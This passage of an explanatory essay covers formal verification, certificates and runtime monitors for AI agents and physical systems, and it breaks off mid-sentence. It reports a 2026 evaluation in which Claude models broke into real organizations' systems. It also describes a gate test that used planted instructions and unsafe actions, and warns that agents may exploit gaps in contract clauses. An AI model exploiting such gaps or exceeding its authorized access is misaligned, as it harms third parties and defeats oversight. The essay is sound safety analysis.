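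In the same study, the proofs seem to have worked well on the part that the developers verified. Fonseca and colleagues searched for mistakes in the verified systems' protocols, in a process that took more than eight months, and found none. They also sampled 555 bug reports from a year's worth for four unverified systems. Twelve of the reports concerned protocols, with at least one for each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger, had more features and had been used far more. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other components that the proofs relied on.

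### WPA2 and the key reinstallation attack

The Wi-Fi failure arose from a gap between two proofs. Green (2017) explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* that WPA2 has two mechanisms. A handshake agrees on a key when a device joins the network, and a record layer uses that key to encrypt the data. In the handshake, the device and the access point start with a shared secret. Each contributes a fresh random number, and they combine the secret and both numbers into a session key.

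Researchers proved the Wi-Fi handshake secure in 2005. According to Vanhoef (2017), "secure" in that proof meant that the negotiated key is secret. Cryptographers separately proved that the encryption was secure.

The encryption needs more than a secret key. It gives each packet a number and uses the key and the number together to produce the stream of bits that hides the message. If a device uses the same number twice with the same key, the stream repeats, and an eavesdropper who knows one of the messages can work out the other. We can write the two guarantees, somewhat simplified, as Hoare triples:

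{shared secret is secret} handshake {session key is secret}

{session key is secret, and no packet number repeats} encrypt {messages are private}

The handshake's postcondition guarantees only half of the encryption's precondition. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens showed how an attacker could make the other half false. The attacker blocks the device's reply to one of the handshake messages, so the access point sends the message again. A vulnerable device that receives the repeated message reinstalls the same session key and resets its packet numbers.

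In the KRACK attack, the attacker never learns the session key, so the theorem about the handshake remains true. The proof's model covered who could learn the key, but it left out repeated messages and therefore a second installation of the key. The proof established what it claimed, but people wrongly took it as a guarantee for the whole protocol. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, notes in its post *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that only portions of the protocol had been verified.

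According to slides from the conference where Vanhoef (2017) presented the attack, the handshake and the encryption each had a proof, but their combination did not. It is hard to say who was responsible for proving the combination. Someone working on the handshake could assume that the encryption would handle packet numbers, and someone working on the encryption could assume that the key had been installed properly. The handshake was 14 years old when Vanhoef and Piessens published their attack, and nobody had found any attack on it except password guessing in more than a decade.

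Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging tools with their proofs as reusable modules, which would raise the same question wherever two modules are combined. A proof assistant can help answer it. If someone had stated the theorem for all of WPA2 and tried to derive it from the two triples above, the derivation would have stopped at the condition on packet numbers. A proof assistant can expose such a gap only if the model includes the installation of keys and someone attempts the combined proof.

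### The misconfigured AI evaluations of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the most recent case, which did not involve a formal certificate. In a set of tests, Anthropic asked its Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Internet access was available, however, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provided the test environments. In six test runs, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

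The testers, like the models, relied on the false assumption. Anthropic ran these tests without the misuse filters and monitoring it normally applies to released models, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. In certificate terms, containment was a deployment precondition shared by many runs, and the instructions stated it although nobody had established that it held.

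Either company could have checked, and Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and identified all three incidents by the following day. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

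PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) attributes the same account to the company's post, so it does not independently confirm the details. The judgement that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment is also Anthropic's. The company said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

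In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, a model was found to have broken into a real organization. The containment condition was false in every run with an open connection, including any in which the model never used it, so this figure does not measure how often the condition failed. An operator who counted only harmful outcomes could conclude that the containment was excellent while the connection stayed open for months.

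A certificate would not necessarily have prevented the incidents. Suppose the world model had contained only the fictional computers, and each action had needed a proof that it affected nothing else. It would have been easy to prove that breaking into a given address harms no real organization, because the model contained none. The checker would have accepted the proof, and someone would still have had to test whether the machines could reach the internet.

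## How is a condition checked at the moment of use, and what follows if it fails?

A program can test some conditions just before an action, such as whether a machine can reach the internet. How much a test establishes depends on what it examines. Some tests check only a stored record, while others compare sensor readings with the model used in the proof. Somebody has to decide in advance what the system will do if the condition fails or the test returns no result in time.

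### Testing a recorded state

The simplest check applies a rule to a record. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, describes such a check for agents that delete files, call other programs or send messages. A language model proposes an action, and a small program decides whether it may run. The resulting certificate is a data structure in Lean called an ActionCertificate. Suppose an agent may delete a file only if the file is in its sandbox, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old:

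| Fields | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `action`, `args` | The proposed call | Delete `report.txt` |
| `state_pre`, `state_post` | The recorded states before and after | The file is there and is 45 days old; the file is gone |
| `pre_pred`, `post_pred` | The rules for the two states | The conditions above; no other file has changed |
| `p_pre_holds`, `p_post_holds` | Proofs that the states obey the rules | 45 is more than 30, and so on |
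| `p_execution` | A proof that the action turns the first state into the second | Deleting `report.txt` from the first list of files gives the second |

The rules must be decidable, meaning a program can always work out whether a given state obeys them. The program tests the first rule, carries out the action, tests the second rule and then issues the certificate.

The proof that 45 is more than 30 doesn't show that the file is 45 days old, because someone may have edited it yesterday with a tool that kept the old date. The last field has a similar limit because it describes recorded states. If another program writes to the folder during the deletion, the real folder may no longer match the record.

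Koomullil acknowledges this limit. The certificates establish that an output meets a stated specification given the system's inputs, and Koomullil does not attempt to prove that the inputs are true of the world. A reviewer could still miss this dependence on the inputs. Lean can list the axioms a proof takes for granted, but the list does not include conditions written into definitions, and the design puts its conditions into the definitions of the states and rules. The list for Koomullil's theorem about sequences of actions is empty, which a reviewer could misread as meaning that the theorem has no assumptions.

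Koomullil tested this gate on file operations in a sandbox, with an agent based on GPT-5. The original plan was to mislead the agent with planted instructions, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The gate blocked 12, short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. But the six actions that got through the gate all obeyed the rules as written. Five were deletions in a sequence with a limit of five, and the gate blocked the sixth. The other moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files did not mention a file's age.

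The gate also let through all six destructive actions that it was supposed to permit. That sample is small, since a gate that wrongly blocked 39% of such actions would still pass all six about one time in twenty. The sandbox supplied the records, so the experiment tested the rules much more than the accuracy of the records.

Cryptographic certificates have the same limit. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* first translates the policy into a polynomial that is zero if the condition holds and positive if it doesn't. An equation a = b becomes (a − b)². If two conditions must both hold, their polynomials are added, and the sum is zero only if both are zero, because neither can be negative. If only one has to hold, the polynomials are multiplied. The agent then supplies a short cryptographic proof that the result is zero.

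Suppose a hotel room costs 850 euros, the recorded fee is 50 and the agent reports a total of 900. The condition "price plus fee equals total" gives (850 + 50 − 900)² = 0, so the agent can produce a certificate. If the hotel really charges a fee of 130, the polynomial is still zero, because the calculation uses the recorded fee. The person who receives the certificate may also be unable to notice the error, since the scheme can keep private inputs hidden. (That is one of its attractions, of course.)

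A claim without a certificate may still be true. One of the paper's examples is a table that correctly gives 2² as 4 but fails the check because it leaves out the intermediate step, 2¹ = 2.

### Monitors derived from a safety proof

Besides consulting a record, a program can keep measuring a physical system and compare the measurements with the model. The difficulty is choosing what to test. In the braking example, a vehicle travelling at 11 m/s, 10 m from the truck, hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 15.125 m to stop. A monitor that tested only for collisions would detect no problem. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that one can often suspend ordinary software when something goes wrong, but nobody can turn back time for a car and try something else. The monitor therefore has to test a stronger condition,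 one that implies the system will also be safe later.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to get that condition from the safety proof. The method starts with a model that a theorem prover has already shown to be safe. The condition is that some run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones. Before the system starts, the prover turns this condition into arithmetic and proves that the arithmetic is right. While the system runs, the monitor only has to compare numbers.

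Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and now contains 99. Water can flow in at up to 1 litre per second, and the controller acts at least once every 2 seconds. The safe choices are then inflows of at most (100 − 99)/2 = 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex has three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | What it tests | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a choice takes effect: does the verified controller allow it? | An inflow of 0.8 fails, because the limit is 0.5 |
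| Prediction monitor | Before a choice takes effect: would it stay safe if the physical system departed from the model by a stated amount? | If the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by 0.2, the limit falls to 0.3 |
| Model monitor | Afterwards: can the model explain what happened? | An inflow of 0.5 should take the tank from 99 to 99.5 litres in a second, so a reading of 99.9 fails |

The reading of 99.9 could mean a valve is faulty or somebody has connected a second pipe. The monitor doesn't identify the cause. It can still detect an unmodeled actor without a list of possible actors, as long as the actor changes something the sensors measure.

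If the monitors accept, the safety proof about the model applies to this run of the real system. If they reject, Mitsch and Platzer's design starts a fallback.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the controller monitor for a simple car whose controller sets its velocity directly. If p is the position relative to an obstacle, v⁺ the proposed velocity (negative when the car is approaching) and T the longest time between decisions, the condition is

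p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

The controller must not alter the recorded position, must choose a velocity at which the car can't reach the obstacle within T, and must reset the clock. If the car is 12 m from the obstacle and T is 1 second, the monitor accepts an approach at 11 m/s and rejects one at 13 m/s, whether a neural network or a person proposed the velocity.

A monitor is itself a program and can contain mistakes. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) used three theorem provers to reduce this risk, and tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary commercial robot hardware. The proofs leave open whether the physical environment behaves as the model describes, so the monitors test this while the robot runs.

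The monitor receives readings at intervals and has no information about what happens between them. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that a fallback starts early enough only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. They note that no safety guarantee is possible for a system that might be infinitely far from its model. Without a known limit, their monitors still detect departures at each reading, but the fallback is only a best effort.

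Monitoring lets engineers prove things about a simpler model, because they can detect when reality departs from it. The tank model, for example, ignores disturbances in the pipes. However, reality will depart from a simpler model more often, and each departure can trigger the fallback.

### Allowing for measurement error

If the model monitor for the tank required a reading of exactly 99.5, it would reject almost every real sensor reading. It has to accept any reading that measurement error could explain. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1 litres, a tank that reads 99 at the start of the second could read anything from 99.3 to 99.7 at the end. This tolerance also lets small departures from the model go undetected. An extra inflow of 0.15 litres per second could pass the one-second test, although it would add 9 litres in a minute. A monitor that compared readings a minute apart would detect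 this, but by then the tank might have overflowed.

For a safety limit, the error has to count against the action. In the braking example, the vehicle needs a gap of more than 20.375 m at 10 m/s. Suppose the speed reading can be wrong by 0.2 m/s and the distance reading by 0.5 m. The true speed may then be 10.2 m/s. Substituting this into the formula gives

10.2²/8 + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.5 × 10.2) = 13.005 + 8.025 = 21.03 m

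The true gap may also be half a metre shorter than the measured one, so the measured gap must be more than 21.53 m. Together, the errors add 1.155 m to the required gap, slightly more than half of it from the error in speed. A measured gap of 25 m still passes comfortably.

Mitsch and Platzer prove monitors correct with such margins, and they also treat errors in the effects of an action. A controller may command one acceleration and get a slightly different one, for instance because a wheel slips. This is harder to monitor than the gap, because there may be no sensor for the quantity that determines whether the model is accurate. The monitor then has to infer that quantity from other readings, such as how quickly the speed is changing.

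The error limits are also conditions, which engineers usually settle at installation. A margin of 0.5 m protects against errors of up to 0.5 m, but not the 5 m misreading considered earlier.

### Combining uncertain checks

Some conditions have no such limits, or concern things that can only be estimated. For these cases, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes CoCo, a method that gives a probability instead of an ordinary monitor's yes or no.

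Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down which combination of them is enough for safety, such as "A₁ and A₂". Next, they build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, given the observations so far. They calibrate each monitor on recorded data so that when its estimate is 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the estimates into a single measure of confidence that the safety proof applies.

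The simplest way to combine the estimated probabilities of two assumptions is to multiply them. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.8, the product is 0.72. This is the exact probability that both assumptions hold if they are independent. Otherwise, the probability can be anywhere from 0.7, if they never fail together, to 0.8, if the first fails only when the second does.

Dependence matters more for redundant equipment, where a single working sensor is enough. If two sensors each work 90% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time when they fail independently, but only 90% when fog always disables both at once. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the calibration error of the product for two assumptions, but their proof requires a form of independence, which they report was approximately true in their experiments.

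The researchers ran two experiments, both in simulation. In the first, a neural network must drive an underpowered car up a hill within 110 steps. The assumptions concern where the car starts, how noisy its sensors are, and whether it moves as the model predicts. In some runs the hill is steeper than the model allows. In the second experiment, an underwater vehicle must stay 10 to 50 m from a pipeline, and in a third of the runs one of its fins may get stuck. They collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle.

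The table gives two measures of how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that the monitor assigns a higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the average difference between the reported confidence and the observed frequency.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
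|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination ranked cases better than either monitor alone. Calibration usually improved too, although the Bayesian estimate for the car was worse calibrated than either monitor. The last two methods need data from both monitors running together, whereas separate teams could develop the monitors if their outputs are multiplied.

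These are useful early warnings, but they fall far short of a certificate. With a ranking score of 0.78, a fair number of unsafe runs will look safer than safe ones. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence monitoring as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

For safety, it is worse to overstate confidence than to understate it. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore repeated the calibration with overconfidence penalised four times as heavily as underconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the 18-percentage-point overstatement of safety in the product monitor's worst confidence band, but raised the monitor's average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the error rose from 0.13 to 0.22, and the overstatement hardly changed. The researchers traced this to the monitor for the second assumption, which became more cautious on average but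 less cautious when it reported confidence above 90%, where an operator would be most likely to let the system act.

### Proofs that allow for delay

A correct and precise reading can still be out of date. One response is to record the reading with its time, because a statement like "the airline quoted 1,080 euros at 10:00" remains true whatever happens to the price. But the agent would be buying the ticket at the current price, so at some point a proof has to account for that price.

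In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, as mentioned earlier, the agent's proof allows for up to n control steps. In each step, the Airlock takes a fresh reading and, if necessary, acts to keep the contract in order. Written out in full, Ciliberto and colleagues require an agent that has seen the view v to prove:

for every active state s that fits v and satisfies the contract, and every active state s′ that at most n control steps can produce from s, the call is permissible in s′

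Suppose the contract allows at most 1,100 euros for a ticket, which the agent's tool buys at the current price. Under the models, the price can rise by up to 5 euros in each control step and by up to another 5 during the purchase. The agent sees a price of 1,080. With n = 3, the most it can pay is 1,080 + 15 + 5 = 1,100, so a proof exists. With n = 4, the most it can pay is 1,105, so there is no proof. If there might also be a fee of up to 10 euros that the agent can't see, the largest n for which a proof exists is 1.

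The agent therefore has to choose how large n should be. A larger n leaves more time to find the proof and have it checked, but it makes the statement harder to prove, and for an expensive ticket the statement may be false. If n is small, the offer may lapse before the checker finishes. The agent could also look for a cheaper ticket, which would allow a larger n.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that when a call runs, the actual state is one of those that the proof covered. This requires the agent to base its request on a view that the Airlock published after the most recent tool call, so that only control steps occur between that view and the new call. Each accepted proof also authorizes only one call. Otherwise an agent could prove once that a payment of 900 euros fits the budget and then make that payment three times.

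n is the number of control steps, not minutes. If a step normally takes a minute but one takes an hour, the price may rise by much more than 5 euros, and the proof will not cover the result. The delay is harmless only if the model of the control step allows for everything that can change during a step, however long it lasts. The proof for the ticket assumes that the installation meets this condition.

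### When a check fails

When a check fails, the system can switch to something simpler, refuse the action or stop. In an older design called Simplex, a monitor sits between an unverified controller and the machine and switches to a simpler controller when necessary. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex uses the same arrangement, but its monitors come with proofs and test the whole model as well as the controller's choices.

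Mitsch and Platzer define a fallback for this arrangement as a program that always makes a choice the verified controller could have made. For the vehicle, full braking is such a choice. If the controller monitor rejects an acceleration before it reaches the engine, the vehicle can brake instead, and the safety proof still applies.

The Airlock, by contrast, refuses the call. Prices can still change and deadlines still approach after a refusal, so the control step also has to choose whether to wait, correct the state or terminate the contract.

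Waiting can be unsafe. Suppose a contract must close by noon, the control step runs once an hour and a refund takes up to 10 minutes. If 65 minutes remain, waiting another hour would leave only 5, so the Airlock has to terminate the contract now. More generally, it must act in every state where waiting one more period could break the contract. If a program cannot identify those states exactly, Ciliberto and colleagues have it test for a larger, simpler set that includes all of them. The Airlock will then sometimes terminate a contract that could have continued.

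#### Conditions on the fallback

The refund in this example works only if the payment provider is available, and it must itself comply with the contract until the contract closes. Braking also depends on the state of the road. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop on a dry road and 20 m on a wet one, where it decelerates at 2.5 m/s². If a monitor detects that the road is wet when the truck is 15 m away, the certificate for accelerating no longer applies, and full braking won't prevent a collision.

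Whatever invalidates the certificate may also disable the fallback, which is a common-cause problem. For example, both may rely on the same faulty distance sensor. The proof that the fallback is safe therefore has to cover the conditions in which it would be needed, not just normal conditions, and the monitor has to trigger the fallback while enough distance, time or money is left.

#### Failures after the action has begun

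Some conditions fail, or can be found to have failed, only when it is too late. In the wet-road version of the braking example, the vehicle accelerates for half a second, reaches 11 m/s and begins to brake. On a dry road it would slow to 9 m/s in the next half second, but the speed sensor reads 9.75 m/s, and a model monitor correctly calculates that the brakes are achieving only 2.5 m/s². By then the truck is 14.56 m away and the vehicle needs another 19.01 m to stop. It hits the truck at 4.7 m/s, the same speed as without a monitor, because it was already braking as hard as it could.

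Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can also restore safety after a departure from the model, but the theorem assumes that the fallback intervenes when the departure starts. A monitor detects the departure from its physical effects, so the fallback intervenes later than that. Engineers have to leave a margin in advance, for instance by verifying the vehicle for wet roads, or find a way to test the road before the vehicle accelerates.

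Some software actions are also irreversible. Once an agent has sent a passport to the wrong address, a failure message from the mail server doesn't undo the disclosure. An ActionCertificate tests its second rule only after the action has run, so only the first rule can prevent harm from an irreversible action. If a deletion removed the wrong file, the program can withhold the certificate and block the next step, but it can't restore the file without a backup.

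#### The cost of a stricter check

Making every check stricter can also block safe actions. Suppose the vehicle measures a gap of 21 m at 10 m/s, with the errors given above. The rule requires 21.53 m, so the vehicle may not accelerate. This refusal is right in the worst case, where the true gap is 20.5 m and the vehicle needs 21.03 m, but needless in the best case, where the gap is 21.5 m, the speed is 9.8 m/s and the vehicle needs only 19.73 m. The monitor has the same two readings in both cases, so any threshold that permits the safe acceleration also permits the dangerous one.

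The experiments with CoCo give a rough idea of how often the proof's conditions are too strict. When the assumptions were false, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed within its limits in 6%. Even a perfect monitor of the assumptions would have raised a false alarm in those cases. Ruchkin and colleagues warn of a much worse case, in which engineers verify a system only for noiseless sensors and a monitor of that assumption then rejects almost every run on a real machine.

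A refusal can also do harm. A vehicle whose sensors disagree may follow its fallback and stop on a railway crossing, and a slow checker may delay a payment until the family loses its booking. The acceptable number of needless refusals depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the proof does not cover.

Better measurements can reduce both kinds of mistake. If the operator installs sensors that halve the errors to 0.1 m/s and 0.25 m, the required gap falls from 21.53 m to 20.95 m. A reading of 21 m is then enough for the vehicle to accelerate with the same guarantee.

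## Which conditions cannot be checked directly?

Better sensors help only if somebody knows what to measure. In 1980 the computer scientist John McCarthy considered what a program would need to know to conclude that a rowing boat will carry people across a river. The oars and rowlocks must be there, unbroken, and the right fit for each other. The boat must not leak or be chained to the bank. Someone can always think of another requirement, so no finite list names everything that could stop an action from having its intended effect. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

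People who row across a river assume that nothing is wrong until they have a reason to think otherwise. McCarthy proposed a formal version of this, called circumscription, in which a program assumes that the only obstacles are those it can infer from the facts it has. If the fact that an oar is broken is added later, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. An ordinary proof can't be invalidated by adding a fact, so if a broken oar would matter, the world model or the certificate's conditions must account for it from the beginning.

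Some conditions can be checked directly, but only with extra time or money. An operator could send a test vehicle ahead to find out how slippery the road is, and a family could ring the hotel about fees before every booking.

Other conditions cannot be checked directly, even with better sensors. No instrument can measure whether a pedestrian standing still now will step into the road in two seconds. A search can find a stray copy of a passport but can't prove that none exists.

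A condition that nobody has thought to state is worse, because nobody knows to look for it. The proof of Verdi, one of the distributed systems described earlier, did not cover memory use, and a server ran out of memory. A monitor may detect the effects of such a gap, but only after they have begun.

An AI agent may find gaps in its conditions by searching for them, not just by accident. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agent that optimizes within a contract's clauses will exploit the places where those clauses protect the parties less than they wanted.

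### Dickson's argument about starting data

A proof about a physical outcome needs a model of how things change and a description of their starting state. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the data for that description will be unavailable for most AI threats in the near term. The most serious threats involve human bodies and minds, so modeling them precisely would require detailed data on the initial state of those bodies and minds.

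Dickson's main example is a new virus. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what it does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body is a separate difficulty. In 2024 scientists at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contained some 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would need about 1.4 zettabytes (1.4 × 10²¹ bytes), and one of the scientists thought a complete map was unlikely within the next few decades.

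Dickson also discusses a footnote in which Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues say that researchers must infer such facts from data and observations, with appropriate caution about what they don't know. Dickson objects that the paper proposes no solution. That is slightly harsh, because cautious inference is the outline of a solution, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't explain how to do it for a human body or how much data it would take.

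Much of the discussion below Dickson's post is about whether we already know the laws of physics that govern everyday events. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that we do. Another commenter replied that nobody can derive the freezing of water from those laws without higher-level experiments. This dispute doesn't affect the argument about starting data, because even if we had complete laws of motion, we couldn't work out from them alone where the pedestrian is standing.

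### Can narrower questions avoid the problem?

One reply to Dickson is that many useful safety questions can be answered with far less data. One example involves DNA synthesizers, machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers could soon build synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The checker in such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, or accept only sequences on an approved list. It would need no information about anyone's body, because biologists would already have used their knowledge of bodies to draw up the list.

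This problem is much easier than the one Dickson describes, but solving it gives a weaker guarantee. A customer might order a pathogen in two harmless-looking halves and join them at home, and a list of known pathogens would not cover a new one.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Dickson's argument applies much more strongly to this broader proposal. A sequence could encode a virus, or someone could insert it into a person's cells with gene-editing tools, and each route to harm depends on different facts. The list avoids depending on these facts only because its specification leaves out part of the harm.

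A commenter on Dickson's post who favours proof-carrying code gives the example of proving that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The proof needs the program and a description of the motors. The commenter also asks how anyone could prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. Each message to the server might look harmless, and the checker doesn't contain the code of every system the program might contact. One could require that the program affect nothing outside itself, but then it couldn't do anything useful.

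Narrowing the question works even less well for advice from a chatbot. Dickson points out that a chatbot's developers can't know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to someone. A true statement or a genuine photograph can also mislead people when it appears out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a robust definition of harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. Developers could use an easier substitute, such as a ban on certain phrases, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes can stop tracking harm when a system optimizes against them, so the system could satisfy the substitute and still give bad advice.

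### Can conservative models cover many starting states?

Another reply is that a proof doesn't need the exact starting state if it covers every state that might be the actual one. A weight on a spring shows how well this can work. With mass m, speed v, spring stiffness k and distance x from the resting point, its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Without friction or outside forces, the total energy E stays constant. Kinetic energy can't be negative, so the spring's energy, ½kx², can't exceed E, and the weight can't be farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point. If k is 200 newtons per metre and E is at most 1 joule, that distance is at most 10 cm. We only need to know that the energy is at most 1 joule, not where the weight starts or how fast it is moving. The bound holds as long as nobody touches the spring.

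One commenter on Dickson's post gives this system as an example where a proof needs no step-by-step simulation. Another doubts that anything so neat exists for complex cognitive systems built from neural networks. The first agrees that the detailed behaviour of such systems is likely to be hard to predict, but still hopes to prove that a system stays within limits that engineers set.

Bridges are a more practical case. Engineers don't know the weight of every lorry that will cross a bridge, so they design it for a maximum load. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that cautious models can work without complete data. Unlike bridge traffic, however, an AI agent or a human attacker might search for the one place where a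 design is weak.

In biology, a conservative rule could refuse every sequence that codes for a protein able to help a virus enter a human cell. The rule would not require a record of any particular body, but it would block some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells. Applying it would also require a reliable way to tell which proteins have this ability, including proteins nobody has seen before. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biological modeling that some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The thousand years are presumably not a forecast, but there is a specific reason for doubt. A model can't over-approximate an effect that the modelers don't know exists, and Hatfield-Dodds points out that the function of around 40% of human RNA is unknown.

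Human behaviour is another difficulty, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat it as nondeterministic. The model lists the things a person might do, possibly with probabilities attached to the results of each, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them. This is a sensible way to avoid predicting what a person will do. The list for a pedestrian could contain every path they could take below a certain speed. But if the person is reading a chatbot's answer, the list would have to include nearly everything a person can do with information, so very few answers would be provably safe.

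Dalrymple and colleagues also respond more generally to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models are presumably possible. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks useful prediction is impossible. But an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan the agent might try. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that no expert can audit.

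### Unmodeled actors

The bound on the spring no longer holds once somebody pushes the weight. If each push can add 0.1 joules, 30 pushes can raise the energy from 1 joule to 4, and the weight can then move 20 cm instead of 10. Without a limit on the number of pushes, the distance has no limit. Engineers can allow for the worst that others might do, state what others may do and rely on it, or prevent others from interfering.

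#### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds don't require predicting anyone's choices, but they can easily be so cautious that no action passes. Suppose the vehicle from the braking example drives along a street with people all along the pavement, 2 m from its path. In the model, anyone can step toward the vehicle at up to 3 m/s at any moment, so someone could be in front of it within 0.67 seconds. To be provably at rest by then, a vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² can travel at no more than 2.67 m/s (9.6 km/h), even if it starts to brake immediately.

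If up to half a second can pass before the vehicle brakes, only 0.17 seconds remain for braking, and the limit falls to 0.67 m/s, which is slower than walking. If the pavement is also 1.5 m away instead of 2 m, a pedestrian can reach the path in half a second, before the vehicle has begun to slow down, so no speed above zero is provably safe.

Drivers routinely pass pedestrians at a distance of 1.5 m because they assume that most people won't suddenly run into the road. The worst-case model omits that assumption by design. The operator could restore it by choosing a lower maximum speed for pedestrians, but the model would then again fail to cover a jogger.

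The same thing can happen with money. Suppose the family's travel contract limits all charges on a shared card to 2,000 euros over 30 days, and a relative who also uses the card may spend up to 100 euros a day. The relative alone could spend 3,000 euros in that time and exceed the limit. If the model sets no limit on the relative's spending, the agent can't get approval even to look up a hotel's rating. The lookup costs nothing, but the constraints have to hold throughout the call, and the relative might exceed the budget while it is running. More generally, Ciliberto and colleagues say that if the outside changes in the model could break the contract during every call, no call can go ahead, and the Airlock's own control step can't satisfy its conditions either.

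#### Stating what others may do

In the early 1980s Cliff Jones extended Hoare's triples to programs that run at the same time and change the same data. His method, rely-guarantee reasoning, adds two conditions to the usual precondition and postcondition. The rely condition R describes the changes other programs may make while the program runs, and the guarantee condition G describes the changes the program itself may make. The precondition must also remain true after any change R permits, because other programs may act before the program does.

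Suppose two agents share an account, and their total spending must stay within 2,000 euros:

| | Relies on (R) | Guarantees (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | All other spending comes to at most 800 euros | Its own spending comes to at most 1,200 euros |
| Shopping agent | All other spending comes to at most 1,200 euros | Its own spending comes to at most 800 euros |

If nobody else uses the account, each agent's guarantee implies the other agent's rely condition, and the total can't exceed 2,000. A verifier can check the travel agent without seeing the shopping agent's code or knowing how it chooses purchases, and vice versa.

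A rely condition describes changes rather than the people who make them, so the modelers don't have to list every person or program that might spend money. But the condition also applies to anyone they forgot. Suppose a teenager in the family has saved the card number and spends 100 euros after the shopping agent has used its full 800. Spending by everyone except the travel agent is then 900 euros, which makes the travel agent's rely condition false even though both agents kept their guarantees.

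Jones's method works best when the other parties are also programs that somebody can verify. There is no such proof of how a pedestrian or a hotel will behave. A certificate can depend on the assumption that the hotel will charge no more than the booked price. The family may have good reasons to expect this, such as a law or the hotel's reputation, but those reasons are outside the proof, and a check just before the booking can't confirm what the hotel will charge next week.

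#### Restricting access

The remaining option is to prevent others from interfering. In the card example, the family could give the agent a separate card that the relative can't use. The model would no longer need a limit on the relative's spending, but the family would have to make sure that the relative has no access to the new card.

Ciliberto and colleagues apply this idea to the certified agent itself, which might otherwise be an unmodeled actor in its own contract. For example, the agent could comply with the contract in every tool call while deleting messages from a mailbox that one of the tools is reading. What the tool could cause would then depend on which agent was present. Someone could model that particular agent, but they would have to study its behaviour and repeat the work for the next agent. They could instead model everything that any agent might do, but that might leave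 no call provable.

Their isolation assumption excludes such interference. It requires that:

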